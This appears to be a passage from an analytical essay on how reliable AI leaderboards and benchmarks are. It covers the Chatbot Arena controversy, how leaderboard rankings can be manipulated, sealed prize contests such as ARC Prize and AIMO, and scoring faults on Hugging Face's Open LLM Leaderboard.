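The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence about scores on Arena itself. The objection to the headline figure is fair. The first version of the paper's abstract described the gain as being "on the arena distribution", while the revised version and the one presented at NeurIPS in 2025 both specify ArenaHard.

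Arena goes too far, though, if it means that the experiment is irrelevant. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from models in general and may be weaker for a model trained on Arena's own prompts, but at least some of the improvement would probably carry over to human voters. A large company would probably gain less, because its models have usually been trained on many ordinary conversations already. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on Arena's data. The flat MMLU scores suggest that what the model learned was specific to Arena-style conversations, although MMLU tests such different skills that it might have missed a broader improvement in writing.

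### Models that stopped appearing

The last of the four complaints was about models that Arena had stopped showing. Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205, out of 243, that had almost disappeared from battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. This affected 88–89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing old models is normal, but it can distort the Bradley–Terry scores. One reason is that the formula assumes a model's strength stays the same, while the questions on Arena change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based mostly on English prompts, and its old results would continue to affect the scores of the models it had faced.

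Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when a model drops out while the mix of tasks is changing, using four models and two kinds of task. Model D lost 90% of its battles against model B on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most battles were on the first task at the start, and the mix then shifted towards the second. When D dropped out halfway through, D and one other model ranked lower than they should have, and the remaining two ranked higher.

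The other problem arises if the models split into groups that are never compared with each other. A chess player in one club can be compared with a player in another only if somebody has played in both. Likewise, if Arena retired too many of the models that link older entries to newer ones, the votes would not determine how the two groups compare. In a second simulation, with seven models, removing most of these links put four of the models in the wrong order.

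Neither simulation shows that the real ranking was wrong. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates and the missing links themselves, and they did not find a disconnected group on Arena. Arena came closer to conceding this complaint than the other three. In its reply, it did not contest the count of 205 and promised to mark retired models clearly. It has kept a public list of them since June 2025.

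### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since tightened its rules on public access much more than its rules on private testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated April 30, 2026, keeps the three older ways to qualify and has a fourth, for models that visitors can try on Arena before their public release. It comes with several conditions:

- The developer must commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.
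- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the developer breaks any of these conditions, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can test the model again. By late October, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* had replaced this version. It requires global public access and omits a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Removing that sentence makes sense because a special system prompt could make the ranked model behave differently from the one people use.

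Under these rules, a repeat of the Maverick case would be a broken promise rather than a disagreement about what the policy meant. But neither version explains how Arena would find out that the ranked and released models differed. If the released model were available only through an API, Arena would have to rely on the developer's word or notice a change in the model's answers.

A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, and usually gets more. At exactly 1,000, the 95% interval would extend about 21 points either way, so a new model's rank could be wrong by many places. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause the test or stop it early, and it publishes the score when the test is over, so a developer can't withdraw the model because the early votes look bad.

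Developers may test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, withdraw any of them and see the results in private, subject only to the site's capacity. If they later release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has received enough new votes. The label now applies more widely than under Arena's 2025 plan, which would have used it only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. But the plan set a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and the current policy gives no number.

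Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It announced in a post about the dataset that it had released the full history of its published leaderboards, but that history doesn't include scores it never published. In 2025 it also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 1 of that year, but the 2026 policy mentions only a fraction of the data.

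### Manipulating votes, prompts and the list of models

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues examined what dishonest voters and developers could do to any leaderboard that uses Bradley–Terry scores. They used about 100,000 public votes on 55 Arena models and did not interact with the live site.

The researchers considered three ways to raise a chosen model's rank: voting insincerely to help it, asking mostly the kinds of questions it handles well, and entering extra models that improve its position. Adding up to 10,000 insincere votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Using up to 10,000 selected prompts raised some by up to 15 places, as did adding ten extra copies of another model. Combining selected prompts with extra models raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten.

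Extra models can change the order of two others because Bradley–Terry rankings behave like the Borda count, an old voting system in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Suppose 40 of 100 voters prefer model A to model B, and 60 prefer B to A. B wins by 60 points to 40. Now someone enters model C, which A's supporters rank between A and B, and which B's supporters rank last:

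- The 40 voters with A first give A two points each, C one and B none.
- The 60 voters with B first give B two points each, A one and C none.

A now has 140 points and B has 120. A has overtaken B, although no voter has changed their mind about either.

This can happen on a small scale without any cheating. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one company's family of models could shift the order of the others by up to four places, though some of this was ordinary noise. In simulations based on Arena data, Hays and colleagues found that some developers could improve their rank substantially by submitting just one or a few copies of their own models.

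Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of insincere votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. In their data, a gain of two or three places took about 2,000 votes, less than 2% of the total. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same gain would take around 100,000. That would be hard to do unnoticed because Arena limits votes per internet address and tries to detect bots. Its coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the researchers' dataset, so they are more exposed to manipulation.

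Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering insincere voting by requiring people to log in, looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, and stopping visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting. The simplest safeguard against extra models is to refuse large batches of similar entries. Fleisig and colleagues also propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, based on a version of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. In the example with A, B and C, B would stay ahead by 73.3 points to 70. On the Arena data, their adapted method reduced the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

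Selected prompts are harder to guard against, because each vote can be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of prompts in one language can't dominate the ranking. The groups would have to be large, because if a language with a few hundred votes counted as much as English, a small number of people could have more influence over the ranking than they do now.

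## Prize money and sealed tests

Chatbot Arena can't hide its questions from the companies it ranks, because every prompt goes to their models. Many prize contests can hide theirs by keeping the test sealed, meaning that the questions never leave machines the organiser controls. The organiser pays the winners on condition that they publish their work. The argument for this arrangement is that money attracts effort, a sealed test makes the scores trustworthy, and publishing the winning code lets other people check the result.

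### What prize money attracts

Bönisch and Losaria identified days when unusually many people joined Kaggle, then looked for an event within two days of each. On April 5, 2011, around the launch of the Heritage Health Prize, 889 people registered, compared with a recent average of 30 a day. But the spike that most exceeded normal variation coincided with a Christmas puzzle about packing Santa's sleigh, and the busiest day, with 30,701 registrations, coincided with a free course. Finding an event near each spike doesn't show that the event caused it, but people evidently join for reasons other than money.

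Registering is also easy. The first Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a series of contests supported by the trading firm XTX Markets, had 16,104 registrations in 2024, but only 1,401 people took part. It was the first contest for 392 users, and 32 of them reached the top 100, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). The newcomers' results are better evidence than the number of registrations that a prize can bring in capable people.

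The ARC Prize has grown much more. Its puzzles, called ARC-AGI, show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, about the same as the year before. The foundation that runs it, also called ARC Prize, offered $2 million for 2026 across two contests and a competition for papers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries for the two contests together. Entries per team rose only from about 10 to about 12, so most of the growth came from new teams. The money and the extra contest probably helped, and coding agents had made it much easier to enter.

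In 2025 the team with the top score received $25,000, while the best paper earned $50,000, according to ARC Prize (2025). The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, worked for NVIDIA, which advertised the result as a breakthrough in cheap reasoning. For a company as rich as NVIDIA, the publicity is worth more than the prize. Similarly, some Parameter Golf entrants were hoping for a job interview.

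### How the ARC Prize seals its questions

ARC-AGI-2, the version of the puzzles used in the 2025 contest and one of the two 2026 contests, has a public set for practice and two hidden sets, semi-private and private, of 120 tasks each. During the contest, entrants see their scores on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize also uses to test commercial models. Scores on the private set determine the winners.

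Entries run on Kaggle's computers under strict limits, which in 2025 were twelve hours on four L4s, a modest data-centre chip. The winning entry cost about $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which comes to about $48 for all 240 hidden tasks. NVIDIA's team fine-tuned a small language model, with four billion parameters, and used test-time training to adapt it to the puzzles it had to solve.

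That entry scored 24.03% on the private set, and the runner-up, the ARChitects, scored 16.53%. An undated leaderboard snapshot from ARC Prize gives some idea of how far scores fell when the private results came out. The ARChitects went from 16.94% to 16.53%, MindsAI from 15.42% to 12.64%, and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. Even the largest drop, Barbadillo's, is only about one and a half standard errors because there were so few tasks. Entrants may also have changed their systems after the snapshot.

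A year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set, and three other teams passed 85%, the contest's long-standing target. The standard error of Chen's score is about 2.6 points, so luck explains almost none of the rise from 24%.

A model can still be familiar with the type of question in a sealed test. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated the numbers in a grid into the correct ARC colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC data. Much of that data is public and intended for training, so this doesn't mean that the private questions leaked. But if the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model can do well by training on many puzzles of that type, and its score will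 overstate how well it would handle a new type. ARC Prize believed this was happening on both of its early tests but couldn't say how much it affected the scores.

### Why sealed tests exclude most commercial models

A contestant who wants to use GPT or Claude has to send each question to a server run by the model's company. The company may promise not to store the questions or train on them, and may well intend to keep that promise, but the organiser has no good way to check. An entry with internet access could also send the questions to its own author.

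ARC Prize allows no internet access during evaluation, so entries can't rely on an API and must include the whole model. A company could submit the weights of a commercial model, but prizewinners must publish their own code and methods, and any outside code must have a licence that allows sharing. In practice, contestants build on open-weight models or train small ones from scratch.

Other organisers accept some exposure to rank commercial models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, with private questions and a public leaderboard covering more than 50 models. Keeping the questions off the web stops crawlers from collecting them for training data, but a company that runs its model on its own servers still receives them. ARC Prize's semi-private set is a similar compromise.

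### Contest scores and commercial scores

A contest's top score is therefore the best result that entrants got from models they could download, run within the limits and share. The best commercial systems may do much better. The table compares top contest scores with those of the best commercial systems on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025 and on ARC-AGI-3 in December 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test made up of small video games with no stated rules or goal.

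| Test | System | How it ran | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVIDIA's team, contest winner | Offline, $0.20 per task | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | API, $2.20 per task | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | API, about $30 per task | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs, contest winner | Offline | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2% |
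| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's adapter | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard harness | 49.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider's adapter | 97.5% |

The comparison is approximate, because the contest scores come from private questions and ARC Prize tests commercial models on semi-private ones. The systems also had very different budgets. Poetiq, an AI company, wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in software that repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but each task cost about 150 times as much as it did for the contest winner. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

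Whether the ARC-AGI-3 contest winner beat GPT-6.2 Astra depends on the harness used to run the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and with it GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher. OpenAI had complained about this in July, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 did far better when the software retained its reasoning and condensed earlier material. ARC Prize has good reason to use the same harness for every company's model, since it wants to compare the models. But contestants can write software specially for these games, so comparing their scores with those of models on the standard harness slightly favors the contestants.

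The contest result is a better guide to what people can run themselves. At the end of 2025, open systems within the contest's limits solved about a quarter of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By December 2026, the best solved nine out of ten without sending anything to a commercial model.

### Fifty olympiad problems

The AIMO contests also run offline. Each final has 50 questions. All the problems have whole-number answers, so a program can score them without judging a proof.

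Numina won the first round, and $131,072, with 29 correct answers. Its seven-billion-parameter model wrote Python code to help with calculations and chose each answer by a vote among many attempts. For the second round, the organisers promised 100 new problems at the level of national olympiads. According to the announcement quoted in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024), these would be "AI hard", requiring reasoning rather than brute-force calculation or guesswork. A team from NVIDIA won with 34 correct answers, using a similar approach with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on long worked solutions.

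The third round allowed much larger models, up to roughly the size of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. By December 1, 2025, partway through the contest, the best public score was 38 out of 50, according to a forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. The three scores don't show a steady climb from 29 to 38, because the problems got harder and the last is an interim public score.

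Each score is also very uncertain. With 34 correct answers out of 50, the pass rate is 68% and the standard error is

SE = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) = 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which is anything from 28 to 40 correct answers. If ten equally good teams at this level entered and their errors were independent, the winner would on average be about five questions above its true level. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic for teams using the same few open-weight models, it would still be three or four questions.

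Still, a team that comes first among a thousand is almost certainly good, even if the team in third place is better, so the prize money isn't wasted. A large reward for reaching a fixed score is harder to defend on a test this short. In the third round, first place was worth about $270,000, but a score of 47 would raise the payout to $1,589,248. A system that could solve 90% of such problems would reach 47 about one time in four, and one that could solve 94% (47 out of 50) would miss it about one time in three. The organisers could have reduced this risk by testing any system that got close on a second set of 50, although good olympiad problems are expensive to write.

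### Questions collected after the deadline

The K Prize goes further than sealing its questions by using ones that don't exist when entrants submit. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski launched it on Kaggle in late 2024. As in SWE-bench, the task is to repair faults in real software projects. Entrants submitted their systems by March 2025, and the organisers then collected faults that people reported after that date, so no system could have been trained on them and no one could have leaked them.

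The winner of the K Prize's first round solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000. Konwinski had pledged $1 million to the first open-source model to pass 90%. At the time, the top systems on SWE-bench Verified were solving about 75% of its tasks. Contamination may explain some of this gap, but K Prize entrants also had to work offline with limited hardware, while the top SWE-bench Verified systems could use the strongest commercial models. SWE-bench Verified is also easier because people screened its tasks. To isolate the effect of contamination, someone would have to run the same system on old and new faults of similar difficulty.

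An organiser who wanted to include commercial models could use new questions of this kind, because a model can't have trained on a fault that nobody had reported yet. The company would still have to leave the model unchanged between the deadline and the test, and an outsider can't easily verify that. Later models can also train on the questions once a round is over, so the next round needs another collection period.

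### What the duty to publish achieves

ARC Prize's 2026 rules require leading entrants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores. Otherwise, an entrant who saw a winning score might decide that the method was worth more than the prize and keep it secret.

Other teams use what winners publish. NVIDIA's 2025 entry combined an improved version of the ARChitects' method, which had won in 2024, with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, the subject of the best paper of 2025. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, then added a program with no neural network to NVIDIA's published solution. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. This isn't directly comparable with 24.03%, which comes from the private set, but it shows that people outside the team could run the winning code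 and build on it.

A team can also publish its code early and still win. In June 2026 ARC Prize (2026) awarded $37,500 for the best open-source ARC-AGI-3 entries so far. Tufa Labs took first place with a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python. Rivals then had four months to study the code, and Tufa Labs still won the final.

The duty may keep some strong entrants away, though. The company Giotto.ai led the 2025 snapshot with 27.08% but was not among the five prizewinners, the last of whom scored 6.53%. A fall of more than 20 points would be far too large to be bad luck, so Giotto.ai more likely withdrew or did not meet the conditions for a prize. If so, the best entry may not have won the contest.

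Publishing a system also doesn't let outsiders fully check its score while the questions are secret. They can read the code, look for faults like those in RoyiRa's caches, and run the system on public puzzles, but they have to trust the organiser for the 91.25% until it releases the private set.

### An entrant's account of the Nemotron contest

NVIDIA's 2026 Nemotron contest on Kaggle shows how a hidden test and shared code can both go wrong in ordinary use. Entrants submitted an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights, to modify the behaviour of NVIDIA's open-weight model, whose own 30 billion parameters they couldn't change. The test had about 500 hidden problems of nine types, such as decoding a cipher or writing a number in Roman numerals.

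Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, took part and gives the public and private scores of seven adapters:

| Adapter | Public score | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-138 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| v18 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Unnamed, June 6 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| v17 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| v15 | 0.828 | 0.840 |
| Reference adapter | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| v6_7 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

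The adapter with the best public score had the second-worst private score. EXP-138 would have been Patel's best result, but Patel did not select it for the final ranking because its public score was unremarkable. The public score was enough to show that v6_7 was clearly worse, but it was useless for choosing among the rest. Among the six adapters that scored above 0.8, the correlation between public and private scores is about −0.04.

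The data doesn't establish Patel's conclusions that the reference adapter overfitted to the public questions and that a stronger model went unselected. All the scores are multiples of 0.004, which suggests about 250 questions in each half and a standard error of around 2.3 points. The reference adapter's drop from 0.856 to 0.832 amounts to only six questions. EXP-138 beat it by seven questions on the private half, but EXP-138 was the best of several, so luck probably raised its private score a little. The six adapters may be almost equally good. In that case nobody could have chosen well among them, and Patel's choice mattered little except for the ranking.

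Small differences in score mattered a lot for the ranking because many teams were close together. Of 4,355 teams, 2,236 scored at least 0.85, but only 66 passed 0.87. The winner reached 0.92 with an unusual approach to the hardest puzzles, in which symbols stand for digits. Solving one of these from scratch could mean searching about 50 billion combinations. Patel had tried to teach the model to search, and it solved at most 7% of the main type. The winning team instead worked out a catalogue of 4,205 symbol patterns in advance, each with its possible solutions, and trained the model to memorise it. The model then only had to recall the possible solutions and check them.

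This score held up on fresh questions, since the team had measured 91.57% on problems it had held back. But the same programs generated the public training problems and the hidden test, so entrants could work out how each type was made. The catalogue would not help with a tenth type of puzzle. Because the test was sealed, the winning score is a trustworthy measure of performance on these nine types, but it is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

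Patel also describes a way to disguise a copied entry. A notebook in Patel's collection loads an adapter that someone else has shared, adds random noise to all 12,010 blocks of weights and saves the result as a new submission. The noise in each block is 20% as large as the typical variation among its weights, which Patel thinks is small enough to preserve most of the original's accuracy. The notebook shows that the trick is easy to set up, but Patel did not submit the altered adapter or measure its score, so it doesn't show whether the trick works or whether anyone has gained from it.

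Even honest sharing makes entries less independent than they look. EXP-138 was based on the recipe of a published solution that also scored 0.85, yet Patel cites that solution as independent confirmation that the approach they both used could go no further. Some of the 2,236 teams at or above 0.85 had probably also started from it or from other shared work, so their number is a poor measure of how many people had solved the problem for themselves.

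## Reproducing a published score: the Open LLM Leaderboard

With a sealed test, outsiders have to trust the organiser's scores. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard took the opposite approach. The models were open and Hugging Face published their answers question by question, so other people could check a score in three ways:

- Rescoring means running the scoring program again on answers the model has already given. The same program should return exactly the same score, so a different result points to a mistake in the published figure. A different program run on the same answers shows how much the score depends on the scorer.
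- Rerunning means having the model answer the questions again. This shows how much the score varies by chance, and whether the released model can reach it at all.
- Re-implementing means writing the prompts and the scoring program afresh from a description of the test. This exposes choices that the description leaves open.

OpenAI's staff reran Parameter Golf's records, but a rerun repeats any fault in the test code. The Open LLM Leaderboard had several such faults in its two years, and people often found them by reading the models' answers.

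### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 one of Hugging Face's research teams tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Developers reported scores without the code that produced them, and most had chosen prompts or settings that suited their own model. The team decided to run every model itself on the same questions in the same order, using an evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

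Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then at the top of the leaderboard, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, staff ran eight models through three programs for the same test, as they explain in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

The original program, by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Stanford's HELM requires the right letter to be the model's most likely next token in its whole vocabulary. A model whose first choice is an irrelevant word such as "Zygote" gets no credit, even if it ranks the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each a letter plus the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly; for example, only the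 harness left out the line naming the subject.

| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

With 14,042 questions, the standard error of an MMLU score is only about 0.4 points, so a gap of 15 points can't be due to chance. The models also ranked differently depending on the program, with Falcon-40B first on the harness and third on the other two. Falcon-7B scored hardly better than random guessing on the original program, but ten points better than guessing on the harness.

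All three programs score a multiple-choice test in a defensible way. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever gave the highest average score, but worried that limiting a model to the four answer letters might help weak models too much. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness eventually changed it to match the original program, and Hugging Face reran all the models.

Even people who used the same harness could get a different score. In August 2023, ykoreeda reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that averaging the harness's subject scores did not give the leaderboard's MMLU score. The maintainers replied that they processed the results with their own code.

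### Why Hugging Face removed DROP

That autumn Hugging Face added three tests, including the reading test DROP. The great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on all the other tests.

DROP's main score, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Hugging Face's post about the test, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, gives an example in which the correct answer is 10. The model wrote 10, left a blank line and then, imitating the format of its prompt, began a new passage about a census. The scoring program was supposed to convert all numbers to a standard form, so it turned the 10 in the answer key into 10.0. But it didn't treat a line break as the end of a word, so it read the model's 10 and the word after the blank line as a single item, which it could not convert to a number. Later steps separated the two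 but left the number as 10, which did not match 10.0, so the model scored zero.

Even with the conversion fixed, the answer would have received an F1 of only 0.25, because the program would still have compared one correct word with the seven it had extracted from the model's output. The model had written so much because the harness stopped it only at the first full stop. This lowered the scores of good models most, since they were better at imitating the prompt's format. The same rule cut off every decimal number at the point, so 12.25 became 12.

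Users had also spotted part of the problem. In the discussion *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), one pointed out a correct answer from Mistral 7B that the program had rejected for the same reason.

Hugging Face tried cutting each saved answer at its first line break and rescoring it. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests, but rescoring could not restore the missing decimals in answers such as 12.25. To get correct scores, staff would have had to rerun more than half of the examples, and the full autumn update had already taken eight years of GPU time, so they removed DROP instead. The harness had followed DROP's official code very closely, so anyone who used that code to check a score would have reproduced the fault.

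### The second version

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests. Models had reached human level on several of them, some models had probably been trained on the questions, and other tests had scoring faults. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the harness had cut off a model's answer at the first colon. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K but did reasonably well on the new mathematics test.

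The six new tests included ones on expert knowledge, long reasoning problems, competition mathematics and following formatting instructions. Hugging Face also began rescaling scores to allow for random guessing, which could change the ranking. Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two choices per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 against 25. But guessing gives 50 on the two-choice test, so A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0. B now has the higher average, 5 against 2, which is fairer because neither model has shown any real ability on the two-choice test.

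Hugging Face had used one fixed version of the harness so that early and late entries were tested the same way, but outsiders with a newer version got different results. For the second version of the leaderboard, staff updated the harness with EleutherAI and spent a couple of weeks checking the scoring code and models' answers by hand, but they missed a large fault in the mathematics test.

### Rescoring the mathematics answers

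The test, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 competition problems. Each prompt included five worked examples that ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and the model was expected to end its response the same way. The scoring program looked for that wording, converted the answer to a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key.

In one case, a model ended with "So it's \frac{1}{9}", the standard typesetting code for the correct answer, one ninth. The program didn't find the sentence it was looking for, so it recorded no answer and marked the problem wrong. Some answers used the right sentence but failed at a later step. For example, the program could not read some matrices and intervals, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

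In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on the second version with a new program, Math-Verify. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that models gained 61 problems on average, or 4.66 points. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek's models nearly tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a box that the old program could not read. The top four places overall stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

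Mathematics was one of six equally weighted tests, so an average gain of 4.66 points in mathematics adds about 0.8 points to a model's overall score. A model that gained 30 points in mathematics would have gained five overall. That could easily move it up 200 places on a leaderboard with thousands of closely spaced entries, where the order of neighbouring models is mostly uncertain.

A confidence interval would have given no warning of any of this, because it assumes that the program marks the answers correctly.

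Users had noticed the low Qwen scores months earlier. When SandInTheDunes asked about them in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a maintainer replied that the models weren't following the format of the examples. That view has some merit, because software that uses a model's output often depends on its format. But the leaderboard already tested formatting separately, and most readers would have assumed that a mathematics score measured mathematical ability.

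### Running the queue

Hugging Face paid for all the computing. It ran evaluations on its own research cluster when other teams weren't using it, and when the cluster filled up, it cancelled evaluations and rescheduled them. In spring 2024, with about 110 models waiting, a user called Walmart-the-bag complained in *Queue is currently very slow* that nothing was moving. Another user offered a way for people to donate computing time. A maintainer replied that this would be hard to set up and would make scores less reproducible, because all models ran on the same hardware in the same setup.

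The leaderboard limited how many models a user or organisation could submit per week, but people got around this. The maintainer complained that "playing the police" took time away from improvements. The limit could also hurt people who followed the rules. One developer could not submit a new model because somebody else had just submitted 11 of that developer's older ones. Hugging Face still let people submit models they had not made, since some authors were in no hurry to get an accurate score. In the second version, it let logged-in users vote on which models to run first.

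In the leaderboard's code, the maintainers kept a list of models that users had flagged. Habib's change *flag model* shows part of this list. The same file also listed models that organisations had asked to keep off the leaderboard.

Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models in all, according to *OpenEvals*, its evaluation team's page. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, a month after rescoring the mathematics answers. In the announcement, the staff member burtenshaw listed leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the work among them was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. Cost was probably part of the reason. One person replied angrily that developers outside the big companies now had nowhere to compare their models. This was a real loss, because few other leaderboards would evaluate a hobbyist's model for free.

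### What still changes a score

Even when the scoring program works, a second attempt at the same test can give a different result.

The wording of the prompt can matter a lot. *What is model evaluation about?*, from the guidebook by Hugging Face's evaluation team, reports that the same model's scores on parts of MMLU can differ by up to seven points between prompts with the same meaning. Such prompts may differ only in whether they label a choice "A", "A." or "A)".

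Most models also choose each token partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open-weight models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The upper figure is too large to be a standard deviation, because the maximum for 30 independent answers is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst runs. One run of such a short test is a poor measure of a model, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten. They also found that the gains reported for several recent training methods were no larger than the variation between runs of the original model.

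The settings that control this randomness also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which determines how often a model picks less likely tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8 points.

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always taking the most likely token. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy results varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of questions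 a model processes at once). Results varied much less when numbers were stored in 32 bits instead of 16.

Using 32 bits for everything takes a lot of computing power. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats on identical hardware and got different outputs from the same model and prompt. They then recalculated just the model's last step in 32 bits, and only when the leading tokens had similar scores. This raised the share of identical outputs by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the GPU, but the benefit disappeared when the model processed eight or more questions at once.

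Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, and its score on AIME 2024 varied by up to eight points. Some of that variation may come from sampling, because even averages of ten runs can differ by several points on a test this short. Switching evaluation harnesses changed the score by one or two points.

### Agents vary more

Agents take many steps, so a small early difference can change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, using two different programs to run the models and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the gap.

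One of these models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run at that score. This already includes the variation between runs, so the rest must come from the choice of tasks:

2.1² ≈ 1.5² (between runs) + 1.5² (choice of tasks)

Averaging ten runs removes most of the first part but none of the second, so the standard error falls only to about 1.6 points. More runs are still useful when comparing two agents on the same tasks. With single runs, the difference in score between two equally good agents like this one would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a reported gain of two points could easily be due to chance.

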